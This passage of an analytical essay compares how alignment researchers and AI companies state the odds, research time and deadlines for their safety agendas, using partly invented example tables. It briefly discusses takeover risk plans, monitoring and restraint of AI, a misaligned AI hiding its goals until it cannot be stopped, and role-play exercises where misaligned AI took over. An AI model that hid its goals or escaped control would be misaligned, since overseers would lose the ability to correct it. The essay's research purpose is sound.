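A year later Wentworth said he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, three for the core concepts and five to make them work in practice. He had published more cautious odds to allow for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. If the work took one and a half to two times as long as he expected, it would finish in 12 to 16 years, at about the same time as AGI, which is one way to arrive at roughly even odds.

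By the end of 2022, he thought the work was on schedule or slightly ahead, with about seven years left. Theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and practical application slightly slower. His median estimate for AGI was now 9 to 14 years away, the same range of dates as before. He was slightly more optimistic overall. Although he didn't publish a new percentage, readers could tell that the agenda's prospects had improved a little and that his expected deadline had barely changed.

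When a reader asked about his deadline forecast, he gave a 20–30% chance of AGI in about five years. He would expect AGI considerably later if the next couple of years passed without an advance as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

The 2022 update also changed the target. Wentworth still wanted AI to learn human values in the long run, but he now thought the first superhuman systems might aim for something else, such as corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from people). If that is an easier target, it could explain part of his optimism, though some of his readers doubted that it was easier, or even that corrigibility was a coherent idea. He didn't give separate odds for the old and new targets, so we can't tell how much of his small rise in optimism came from the change.

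Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) restated the plan at length and repeated the 18 to 24 months, but gave no overall odds and no date for AGI. He repeated an older estimate of roughly 10% for a rival approach, in which developers train models on human feedback and fix problems as they appear. That estimate doesn't specify a number of years either.

The 2023 version did add a clearer idea of what progress would look like. Wentworth hoped to prove a theorem showing that certain structures inside trained systems tend to match certain structures in the world around them. Researchers could then look inside an AI, find a suitable goal among its concepts, and direct the system toward it. Meanwhile, he and his collaborator David Lorell were testing the theory on an image generator, which they hoped to turn into a simple product so they could learn from its users whether the theory worked.

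They spent three or four months trying the quickest route to an image editor, and the product didn't work. They later considered this approach a fairly major mistake because it had taught them so little.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope of the field maturing soon, and that this had lowered his probability of a good outcome. He had no firm number but said it was definitely below 50%. This is his only restatement of his odds that is comparable to his 2021 estimate, and the comparison is inexact because in 2021 he was estimating the chance that his plan would work in time, and a good outcome doesn't require his plan to succeed. His estimate for the plan may therefore have fallen further than the two statements suggest.

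### What lowered Wentworth's odds

Wentworth blamed the field's failure to mature, which is news about the agenda. In a related 2022 prediction, he had given a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Suppose he had also given his plan a 70% chance of success if the field converged on time and 45% if it didn't. His overall estimate would then have been 55%. After two years without convergence, it would have dropped to 45%, even with no change in the deadline forecast.

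But his deadline forecast had also changed, and it now had two peaks. He thought AI might be able to improve itself within two or three years if the excitement about OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, was justified. His best guess was that the excitement was overblown, in which case about ten years seemed reasonable. The slower date falls within his original range, while the faster one is at least four years before that range begins. He didn't say how much of the fall in his odds came from the faster scenario.

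Wentworth also now expected to do more of the work himself, with Lorell. They had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track, which implies 30 to 40 years of work at their existing pace if ten years were available. Two years earlier he had thought seven years would be enough, but he had then expected much more help from a maturing field, so the agenda itself had not necessarily become harder. He thought their results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. He also thought another threefold or fourfold increase in productivity was plausible, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

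Wentworth's post at the end of 2025 gave neither odds nor a date for AGI. He described one solid mathematical result, about the information different minds would use to summarise the same thing, and called the search for the next one wide open. In the faster scenario from 2024, AI would be able to improve itself between late 2026 and late 2027, so under his own rule he would have had to change strategy by mid-2026 at the latest. He was planning more exploratory theory only six months before that, so he probably still thought the slower scenario more likely.

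One of his critics thought the pair had jumped from a few examples to a general theory and had made little progress, given how close to success they had said they were. The critic also argued that human concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI might not have them for researchers to find. The first objection is mostly about speed and would matter less with more time. The second would lower the highest chance of success the agenda could reach, even if a treaty gave researchers more time.

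### MIRI gives up on an agenda, then on the field

Wentworth thought in 2021 that MIRI, the nonprofit from the opening example, had been asking slightly the wrong questions. MIRI's leaders had recently lost faith in some of their own work. From 2017 they had looked for foundations for AI that didn't rely on the usual method of training networks by many small adjustments. In December 2019 they reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares said the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

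Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was inherently too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. These explanations imply different chances of success over time. If the theory was wrong, the agenda could never have worked. If MIRI had carried out the research badly, another team might still succeed. If the problem was only harder than expected, it might need another twenty years. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

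Soares also said that they had been moving too slowly, considering how far off AGI might be, but he didn't say that his forecast for AGI had changed. His remark can be read as a revised view of how fast the research was going. A team that expected to cover half the distance in three years and covered a tenth of it has learned that its research is slower than it thought, even if this matters because of a fixed deadline. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) fits this reading, since it attributed the decision to less concrete progress than expected and announced a search for approaches with better odds.

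The 2020 decision therefore mostly reflects news about the agenda itself, although a reader can't tell how much its chance of success would have fallen if fifty years of research were guaranteed. Outsiders couldn't check, because MIRI kept most of this work private. MIRI published its total spending, slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, but that figure included other research and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

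MIRI's 2024 strategy statement is much harder to separate into news about the time left for research and news about an agenda's chances, partly because it covered the whole field and not one agenda. On the time left, MIRI reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that those staff now thought it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. MIRI also wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were working on topics that didn't address the main difficulties or were assuming those difficulties away. This bears on agendas' chances, but it may not be a revision, because MIRI's research leaders were already pessimistic about most alignment proposals in 2020.

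A third change was that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, so persuading governments to stop AI development looked more achievable. This was separate from both parts of the estimate, and an organisation could reasonably move from research to policy because of it without becoming more pessimistic about research. MIRI said its hope for a technical solution in time had also declined, but the size of its strategic shift doesn't show by how much.

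At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress on alignment "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster" and that a catastrophe was extremely likely without an international suspension of frontier AI research. "Too slowly" again combines the speed of research with the time available. According to its newsletter, MIRI wanted the halt to last "a very long time", until the world found a realistic path forward. It didn't estimate how many years that would take, though a government would need that number to negotiate a halt.

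MIRI's staff disagreed about some of this. Lisa Thiergart, one of the staff, argued in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and should keep a substantial share of its attention. An outside commenter worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard and the field then appeared to make progress, people would stop believing its other warnings. Another replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if MIRI turned out to be wrong. This is a good principle, but readers can only apply it if they know in advance what progress MIRI considers very unlikely, and by when.

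### Amodei's separate dates for interpretability and AI

Dario Amodei came closer to the proposed format than Wentworth or MIRI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he thought it likely that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He worried that AI with the abilities of a country of geniuses might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He gave a criterion, a research time and an arrival date for such AI, so a reader who disagrees with the date can replace it and keep the research time.

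Amodei gave a research time of "5 to 10 years", but not the probability of success after five years or after ten. Readers could take the range to mean a 20% chance of success within five years and 80% within ten, or 50% and 95%. For someone who expects dangerous AI in five years, the agenda's chance of success is two and a half times as high under the second interpretation.

According to AiNews.com's *Anthropic CEO*, Anthropic also aimed to have tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most model problems. This is compatible with the longer estimate if the tools only have to work on the models of 2027. The 2027 date was also a target, like OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years, and a company can set a target that it has only a 20% chance of meeting.

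In another essay, published in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, according to Fortune (2026). This is perhaps his most explicit statement on the subject so far. The new date, no later than January 2028, is close to the old one, but he had previously described 2026 or 2027 as a possibility, and Fortune presents the new date as what he expected. A forecaster who raises the probability of AI by a given date from 30% to 70% has made a large revision, even though the date hasn't changed.

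Amodei doesn't appear to have revised his 5 to 10 years for interpretability, which would end between April 2030 and April 2035. If he was right about both timelines, reliable tools would arrive roughly two to seven years after human-level AI. The arrival of human-level AI is only a stand-in for the deadline, however. Fortune reports that he expected the technology to spread through society slowly enough that it would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. It also notes that he has predicted AI capabilities more accurately than their consequences. Slow adoption by employers might give safety researchers little extra time, since the most dangerous systems could be the ones AI companies use internally.

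Other researchers revised their views of interpretability in both directions. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues against its author's earlier view that interpretability research is a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems. Another researcher was known for attacking almost every argument that interpretability is useful. By about the start of 2025 he had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

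Both revisions reflect news about the agenda, and they don't necessarily conflict. One person lowered their estimate of the chance of highly reliable detection, while the other raised their estimate of the chance of useful progress. The same forecast could give the first a 5% chance and the second a 60% chance.

### Davidad's plan: promising but probably late

The second of those researchers also reviewed a plan by David "Davidad" Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Davidad wants to use powerful AI only when a mathematical proof, checked against a detailed model of the world, shows that the AI's proposed actions meet agreed safety requirements.

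The reviewer decided after fifteen minutes with an early description of the plan that it could never work, then changed his mind after thinking about it properly. He came to believe it was the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger, but that it probably wouldn't happen in time. These judgments fit a curve where the chance of success stays low for a long time and eventually becomes reasonably high, but he gave no probabilities or number of years.

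Two years after first writing about the plan, the reviewer considered it on track politically and behind technically. Davidad had secured about $74 million over four years and built a coalition of supporters. But Davidad had gone straight to the third of the plan's four stages, and nobody had published a small demonstration, such as applying the method to the video game Super Mario. The reviewer thought that if such a demonstration was as simple as people had suggested, someone should have made one by then. The lack of prototypes was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending such plans more often to policymakers.

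The missing demonstration is weaker evidence against the method's simplicity if nobody seriously tried to produce one. Suppose the method had a 50% chance of being as simple as its supporters hoped, and a serious two-year attempt would produce a demonstration 80% of the time if it is that simple and 20% of the time if it isn't. If a serious attempt failed, the chance that the method is simple falls to 20%. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone made a serious attempt, it falls to 40%. The reviewer knew of one group that might have tried, and Davidad had been busy setting up his programme, so the smaller drop seems closer to the truth.

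As a fallback, developers could give up formal proofs and build AI from parts that engineers can understand and test, as they do with other software. This might be ready sooner, but it would meet an easier criterion. A forecaster would need a second curve for it, because adding its chance of success to the original plan's would overstate how close the proofs are.

### When the number of years changes the plan

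The number of years available also affects which agenda people choose. The AI company Conjecture has worked on "cognitive emulation", which aims to build useful AI that falls short of superintelligence and whose reasoning people can follow. One defender of the approach called it a grubby engineering compromise. He wrote that with 200 years and an unlimited budget, the plan would look very different and he would feel very secure about humanity's future.

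The 200-year plan would include solving P versus PSPACE, an open problem in the theory of computation, and developing much better ways to prove that programs do what they should. With that much time he would not work on cognitive emulation, so asking for its chance of success after 200 years would miss his point.

The defender was replying to a critic who thought even the compromise was too slow. The critic preferred to make AI agents built from today's language models follow instructions well enough, because developers are likely to build those first anyway. He asked what chance of success this approach would need to be a better bet than the slim chance of a long enough pause. The answer depends on both success curves and the chance of a pause. Here are two invented plans.

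| Years available | Quick compromise | Slow foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 4% |
| 50 | 35% | 60% |
| 200 | 35% | 95% |

Suppose researchers will have 10 years, or 200 if governments agree to a very long pause, and must commit to one plan now. The foundations are the better choice only if the chance of the pause is above about 26%. With an even chance of a pause, the foundations have a 49.5% chance of success and the compromise has a 30% chance. If the researchers could find out how much time they had before choosing, their chance of success would be 60%.

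Anyone who reports a 95% chance of success given 200 years should say whether the researchers know from the start that they have 200 years. They could know this if a treaty delayed dangerous AI for that long. If dangerous AI instead happens to take 200 years to arrive, they may spend the whole time preparing for it to arrive within ten.

Researchers can avoid some of this problem by switching agendas, though the best order depends on what kind of warning they expect. If they might suddenly be given centuries, they can begin with the compromise and lose little by starting on the foundations ten years late. Wentworth does the reverse. He works on the foundations and plans to switch to something quick when only 18 to 24 months remain. This works well if he can recognise that moment, but if dangerous AI arrives with six months' warning, he may have a much better theory and no time to use it.

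Slow research might still help after a short deadline if AI systems can finish it. The reviewer of Davidad's plan accepted that giving a future AI researcher a half-finished theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. People could have spent the time on work with immediate uses, and a mistaken theory might send the AI researchers in the wrong direction.

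The table lists this section's statements, with "blank" where the person or organisation gave no figure or description. None of the statements gives probabilities for two different numbers of years.

| Statement | Success criterion | N | Probability | Deadline | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Plan*, 2021 | AI that learns human values and acts on them | Blank (8 years, revealed in 2022) | Better than 50% in time | AGI in 10–15 years (median) | Slightly more optimistic in 2022 |
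| Wentworth, 2022 | Same in the long run, possibly an easier first target | About 7 more years | Blank | AGI in 9–14 years | Odds lowered in 2024 |
| *The Plan − 2023 Version* | AI pointed at a suitable goal among its own concepts | Blank | Blank | Blank | Odds given in 2024 |
| Wentworth, 2024 | A good outcome | Blank | Below 50% | 2–3 years or about 10 | Blank |
| Wentworth, 2025 | Same as 2023 | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
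| MIRI, 2020 | First AGI built on foundations that people can align | Blank | Too low to remain the main focus | Blank | Wider pessimism about the field in 2024 |
| MIRI, 2024 | The field prevents human extinction | Blank | "Very unlikely" | AGI in 9 years (median of staff poll) | Same view in December 2024, no number |
| Amodei, 2025 | Reliable diagnosis of problems in very advanced AI | 5–10 years | Likely, no number | Possibly 2026 or 2027 | AI date restated in 2026; research time blank |
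| Review of Davidad's plan, about 2025 | AI able to end the period of greatest danger | Blank | Probably not in time | Blank | Blank |
| Defence of Conjecture's approach | Safe AI, by a different plan | 200 years | "Very secure", no number | Blank | Blank |

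## Estimates of catastrophe risk under different amounts of delay

Some forecasters give separate probabilities for months, years and a decade of preparation. They estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe if the world has that long to prepare, rather than how likely one agenda is to succeed.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes five plans that differ in political support for safety work and in lead time. Under Plan A, governments cooperate closely and researchers have about ten years for safety work while AI capabilities rise slowly. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time. Under Plan C, the leading AI company is two to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses that lead for safety work. It aims to hand this work over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover is "janky".

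Under Plan D, the company's leaders offer little support, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is trying, so building political will is most useful. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

The 68-percentage-point drop in risk, about seven points a year, may not be due only to the ten years of research, because the people in Plan A also have more money, more cooperation and more willingness to stop when something looks dangerous. This table separates the effect of time from the effect of effort. The 75% and the 7% come from Greenblatt, and the other two numbers are invented.

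| | Almost no extra time | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost no safety effort** | 75% | 60% |
| **Careful, well-funded effort** | 45% | 7% |

Here ten years lower the risk by 38 points if people use them well and by 15 points if they don't. If careful effort alone would lower the risk to 10%, the ten years would lower it by only three more points. Both versions are consistent with Greenblatt's 7% and 75%. Governments might also cooperate because AI was slow to arrive or visibly dangerous, so the 7% may describe cases where the years happened to be available rather than cases where somebody granted them.

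Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, based on how likely each plan is as well as how risky it is. If Plan A had a 5% chance of happening, removing all of its remaining risk would lower the overall risk by about a third of a percentage point, while lowering the risk by ten points under a plan with a 40% chance would lower the overall risk by four points. Political work can still be valuable, because moving five percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 3.4 points.

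### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for delaying superintelligence. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

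Daniel Kokotajlo explains the plan in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The two governments would ban the rapid, AI-driven research that could produce superintelligence within a few years. Companies would publish how they train their most powerful systems, and others could catch up. If the deal collapsed, the governments would destroy the computing hardware built since it began, so that nobody could race even faster than before.

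AI would keep improving for most of the decade. Development would stop for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment. It would stop again in the 2030s, once AI matched top human experts and people could no longer safely control anything stronger. Researchers would first build systems to monitor and restrain AI, then train expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative. Vast numbers of these AIs would then research more reliable ways to align superintelligence.

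The authors put the chance of something like this plan happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even if it does. A column by the Japanese company Timewell reports a lower range of 3–15% for the plan happening, perhaps because that range leaves out similar plans. The column also reports that the authors consider Plan D the most likely, at 25–50%.

That Plan D is a different plan from Greenblatt's, though Greenblatt is one of the six authors of *AI 2040*.

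| Plan | Greenblatt | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| A | Close international cooperation, about ten years | US–China deal, superintelligence in 2040 |
| B | US government secures one to three years | US spends its lead on safety and tries to hold China back |
| C | Leading company spends a lead of two to nine months | US spends its lead on safety, a few months at most |
| D | Small team with little support | Companies race at full speed |
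| E | Almost no effort | – |
| S | – | Governments stop the creation of new AI |

The AI Futures Project's Plan D is probably closer to Greenblatt's Plan E, so multiplying the 25–50% by Greenblatt's risk for Plan D would multiply the probability of one situation by the risk in a different one.

The 7% and the 15% for the two versions of Plan A are also hard to compare, because Greenblatt's 7% is for AI takeover, while Kokotajlo's 15% is for "total catastrophe." That could include other disasters he worries about, such as a world war or a dictator who controls the AI systems. Kokotajlo would agree with Greenblatt about takeover if other disasters made up 8 points of his 15%, but he would think takeover about twice as likely if it made up all 15.

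The amount of research time differs too. Greenblatt's ten years are the time available for safety work. In *AI 2040*, ten years is the length of the delay, so researchers would have about fourteen years from mid-2026 until superintelligence, compared with about four without the deal. To estimate how much the deal would add to an agenda's chance of success, a forecaster should therefore compare the chance after fourteen years of research with the chance after four, instead of using the chance after ten.

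Even the fourteen years could become longer, because the plan lets governments extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If the deal held and everyone could tell whether alignment was solved, misaligned superintelligence would never be built, however slow the research was. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. He expects the risk of this to be highest early in the deal, when regulators and scientists have less experience. The next most worrying failure is that the deal breaks down.

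### How long Kokotajlo thinks alignment would take

Kokotajlo also makes looser statements about the research itself, which are closer to a success curve than his 15% is. He thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed would finish in a few years.

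He gives a criterion, several amounts of time and two very different effort paths, but no exact probabilities. Someone could turn his answers into a curve of the whole field's chance of success that stays below 50% for at least ten years with human researchers and rises much faster once AI researchers can help. But the AI researchers have to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on their work. If there is a 70% chance that people can build such researchers within ten years, and an 80% chance that those researchers then solve the rest of the problem in time, the chance that both happen is 56%.

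Kokotajlo gives several reasons why months won't be enough. A capable, misaligned AI might hide its goals until people can no longer stop it, so researchers can't rely on testing for every failure and fixing it. Developers may also have to stop and retrain their systems several times as designs change. And a safe method might need ten times as much computing power, and building that capacity could delay the method's use even after the research had succeeded.

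He thinks people will probably solve alignment if they carry out Plan A really well, but that overall they won't solve it in time. These views are consistent because he doesn't expect Plan A to happen. If the risk were 15% with Plan A and, say, 60% without it, a 5% chance of Plan A would give an overall risk of about 58%, and a 20% chance would give 51%.

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one that went badly, governments restricted the computing power for AI development without requiring companies to publish their research. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the AI systems couldn't do alignment research themselves, so alignment research made little progress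 over several years. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls that roughly two exercises went this way.

These exercises show how a government could delay superintelligence for years and still leave researchers without the people and tools they need. They can't measure how likely alignment is to succeed, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned.

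### Longer delays

Some people want a delay of more than a decade. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader prefers a plan that would gain more than 25 years, or else heavy limits on the supply of computing power, which he thinks would gain 15–30 years in many cases. Another wants time to enhance human intelligence, and guesses that he disagrees with the announcement because he thinks alignment is much harder. He writes that we could be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. On that view, the chance of success might still be close to zero after ten years, and a short delay would achieve little.

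Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that governments probably couldn't keep it going. A deal with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about an 18% chance of collapsing within ten years and a 40% chance within 25. If he became convinced that a deal could last for decades, he might support a longer halt without changing his views on alignment research.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

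Kokotajlo compares even Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. A six-chamber revolver with one bullet gives a 17% chance of death, which is close to his 15% estimate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you, because superintelligence might cure ageing and most illnesses. If people wait until it is safer to build, many will die in the meantime.

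His simplest model leaves out the option of waiting. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. On these assumptions, launching immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone were below about 97%.

Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk over time. With an initial catastrophe probability p₀ and a yearly reduction g, the risk after t years is:

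risk after t years = p₀ × (1 − g)^t

Each year of delay removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. A 50% risk that falls by 5% a year is 47.5% after one year and about 30% after ten. A fall of five percentage points a year would instead bring it to zero in ten years.

The best time to launch is when another year of research would save as many expected years of life as waiting would lose. In the simplest version of this model, which does not discount later years, this happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r = −ln(1 − g). The table applies these formulas to an initial risk of 50%.

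| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 49% | 45% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 45% | 30% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 40% | 32% | 5% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | Under 0.1% | 3.9 years | 3% |

In the model, the best wait is longest when research lowers the risk at a moderate rate. If research barely lowers the risk, waiting doesn't help much, and it is best to launch immediately. If research lowers it very quickly, a short wait is enough.

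How much an extra year or two would lower the risk depends on how fast research reduces it. Two years would lower a 50% risk by about five points if research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and by 37.5 points if it removes half. Bostrom works through a range of assumed rates, but nobody has measured the true rate.

The formula also implies that the risk approaches zero if people wait long enough. Suppose that 20 points of the initial 50% come from problems that research can never solve, and the other 30 points shrink by 5% a year. The risk after ten years would then be about 38% instead of 30%, and it would never fall below 20%. The formula also assumes that research reduces risk most in the first year, which is a poor fit for an agenda that needs several discoveries, one after another.

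The model counts only the interests of people alive today. The main objection is that extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Counting those generations could justify much longer delays, as Bostrom himself has argued in earlier work.

The recommended wait can also change for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, the recommended wait could be longer, even if researchers had learned nothing about alignment. The old and the sick also have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. So a recommended delay of four years isn't an estimate of how long alignment will take.

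Bostrom's risk is also narrower than Greenblatt's, because it covers only human extinction, while Greenblatt's covers AI takeover, which could leave many people alive. Someone who thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone could give a 40% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of extinction. Putting Greenblatt's 75% into Bostrom's formula would therefore overstate the risk of extinction unless every takeover caused it.

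### Time before and after AGI is ready

In Bostrom's more detailed model, the rate of progress varies by phase. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what the final one will look like. In Phase 2, AGI is ready to deploy but its developers hold it back, so researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress is very fast for the first weeks or months (Phase 2a), still fast for about a year (2b), back to roughly its Phase 1 pace for several years (2c), and then very slow (2d).

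Here is an example with an initial risk of 50% and invented rates.

| Phase | Length | Yearly reduction | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| 2a | 3 months | 80% | 26% |
| 2b | 1 year | 30% | 18% |
| 2c | 3 years | 5% | 16% |
| 2d | 10 years | 1% | 14% |

The three months in Phase 2a lower the risk more than the five years before them, and the last ten years lower it by less than two percentage points. The value of an extra year therefore depends on when it comes. In this example, it would be worth much more just after AGI is ready than at any other time, if developers could hold the system back safely.

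Bostrom advises moving quickly toward AGI and then being prepared to pause before launching it widely. In some versions of his model, even speeding up Phase 1 is worthwhile because it lets researchers begin Phase 2 sooner. The AI Futures Project also wants researchers to spend years working with very capable AI, but favors a much slower approach. They disagree partly about whether people could control such systems while studying them. If a misaligned AGI escaped during Phase 2a, the most productive months for research would also be the most dangerous.

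A pause at the right moment might also be hard to arrange. Bostrom thinks the simplest kind is for the leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, though he warns that this might lead developers to continue in secret or leave companies with much more hardware when the pause ends. If either effect made a later race more dangerous, a badly designed delay could raise the risk of catastrophe even if researchers made progress during it.

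### Learning that a system is safe

Bostrom also models safety tests. Before any testing, the new AGI's chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages to 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time.

If developers ran one such test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%, though the test would not change how dangerous the system was. So when a forecaster lowers an estimate of catastrophe risk after a year of delay, readers need to know whether researchers made AI safer or learned that it was already safer than they feared. An agenda for making AI safer would have succeeded only in the first case, while an agenda for developing safety tests might count a reliable test as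 a success whether the system passed or failed.

In this version of the model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and to wait longer if it keeps failing. As in *AI 2040*, nobody chooses the exact number of years in advance. A success curve would still help a government judge how long a pause might last.

### From the world's risk to one agenda

None of these estimates gives the chance that a particular agenda, such as interpretability or Wentworth's theory, will succeed, because the risk of catastrophe could fall just as much through better regulation or a different agenda's success.

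An agenda's contribution depends on its chance of success, the chance that developers adopt the result, and how much the result would then lower the risk. These two invented agendas make the same contribution after ten years.

| | Monitoring tools | New theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in ten years | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption after success | 75% | 75% |
| Fall in catastrophe risk if adopted | 5 points | 40 points |
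| Expected fall in risk | 3 points | 3 points |

With twenty years of research, the chance of success might rise to 85% for the tools and 40% for the theory. The expected fall in risk would then be about 3.2 points for the tools and 12 points for the theory. An estimate of the world's risk after ten years does not show that the theory would gain so much more from a longer delay. A funder also cannot add up the contributions of several agendas to get the total fall in risk, because two methods may prevent the same catastrophe.

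A catastrophe can happen even if alignment succeeds, so a high risk of catastrophe doesn't mean that every agenda is likely to fail. In one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, people aligned the AI systems, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

Greenblatt's plans would still be useful to someone drawing a success curve, because each combines an amount of time with a rough level of support. The team behind the monitoring tools could estimate its chance of success under each plan, and readers could weight those estimates by how likely they think each plan is. To separate the effect of time from that of support, the team would also need to estimate its chances in at least one mixed case, such as Plan A's ten years with only Plan D's small team and limited computing power.

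## What organisations publish and why success curves are rare

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, with the goal of working out within four years how to align superintelligence. The company promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem over those four years. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, check that people could trust it, and then run it on a huge scale to solve the rest of the problem.

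In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. OpenAI therefore published a success criterion, a number of years and part of an effort path, which is more than most of the researchers and groups discussed so far have published. It didn't publish a probability. It described itself as "optimistic" but "not guaranteed to succeed", which fits a 30% chance about as well as a 90% chance.

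In *24*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Leike described some of the intermediate steps in an interview with Filan (2023). By the end of the second year, he wanted to know which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. He wanted the automated researcher to be mostly finished by the end of the third year, leaving a year for it to help solve the alignment of superintelligence.

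He could have turned these steps into a value for F(4). Suppose the team had a 60% chance of finding the techniques on time, a 60% chance of then finishing the automated researcher, and a 50% chance of then solving the rest. Its chance of success in four years would be 18%. These probabilities are invented, but someone who disagreed with them could say which one seemed too high or too low.

The four-year timeline also depended on AI progress. Leike's team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it too weak to help much. He told Filan that if better models came late, the project might take longer "but for the best reasons", because superintelligence would be further away too. Slow AI progress would therefore lower F(4) and move the deadline later.

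OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, after both leaders left and about a year before the first of Leike's milestones was due. If OpenAI had published an 18% chance of success for this team with this much computing power, nobody could now score that forecast fairly, because the company stopped providing the effort it assumed.

### Five documents from three companies

The table compares the Superalignment announcement with four other strategy documents, two of which describe Anthropic's overall approach at different times. The five documents are a small sample, chosen because each sets out a leading developer's own plan for making AI safe.

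| Document | Success criterion | Time | Probability | Probability for a given time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023 | Evidence that convinces the field | Four years | "Optimistic" | None |
| Anthropic, *Core views on AI safety*, 2023 | Better safety techniques and better tests, with no finishing line | Very powerful AI perhaps within a decade | None | None |
| Anthropic, *Putting up Bumpers*, 2025 | An aligned model at about human-expert level | "Short timelines" | "Fairly likely", then "very likely" | In words, for short timelines |
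| Google DeepMind, technical safety approach, 2025 | Safeguards that pass new checks at each level of capability | AGI plausible before 2030 | None | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap, 2026 | Separate goals in four areas | Long timelines for some goals | "High" and "moderate" confidence | In words, for parts of one goal |

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) covers three possibilities: current techniques might be nearly enough to align advanced AI, much more work might be needed, or the problem might be unsolvable. Anthropic didn't say how likely it considered each one. If it had given the last a 20% chance, readers would know that it put the whole field's chance of success at no more than 80%. Governments could use that number, because Anthropic also said that if the problem was unsolvable, it would try to show that safety techniques were inadequate and push for a halt.

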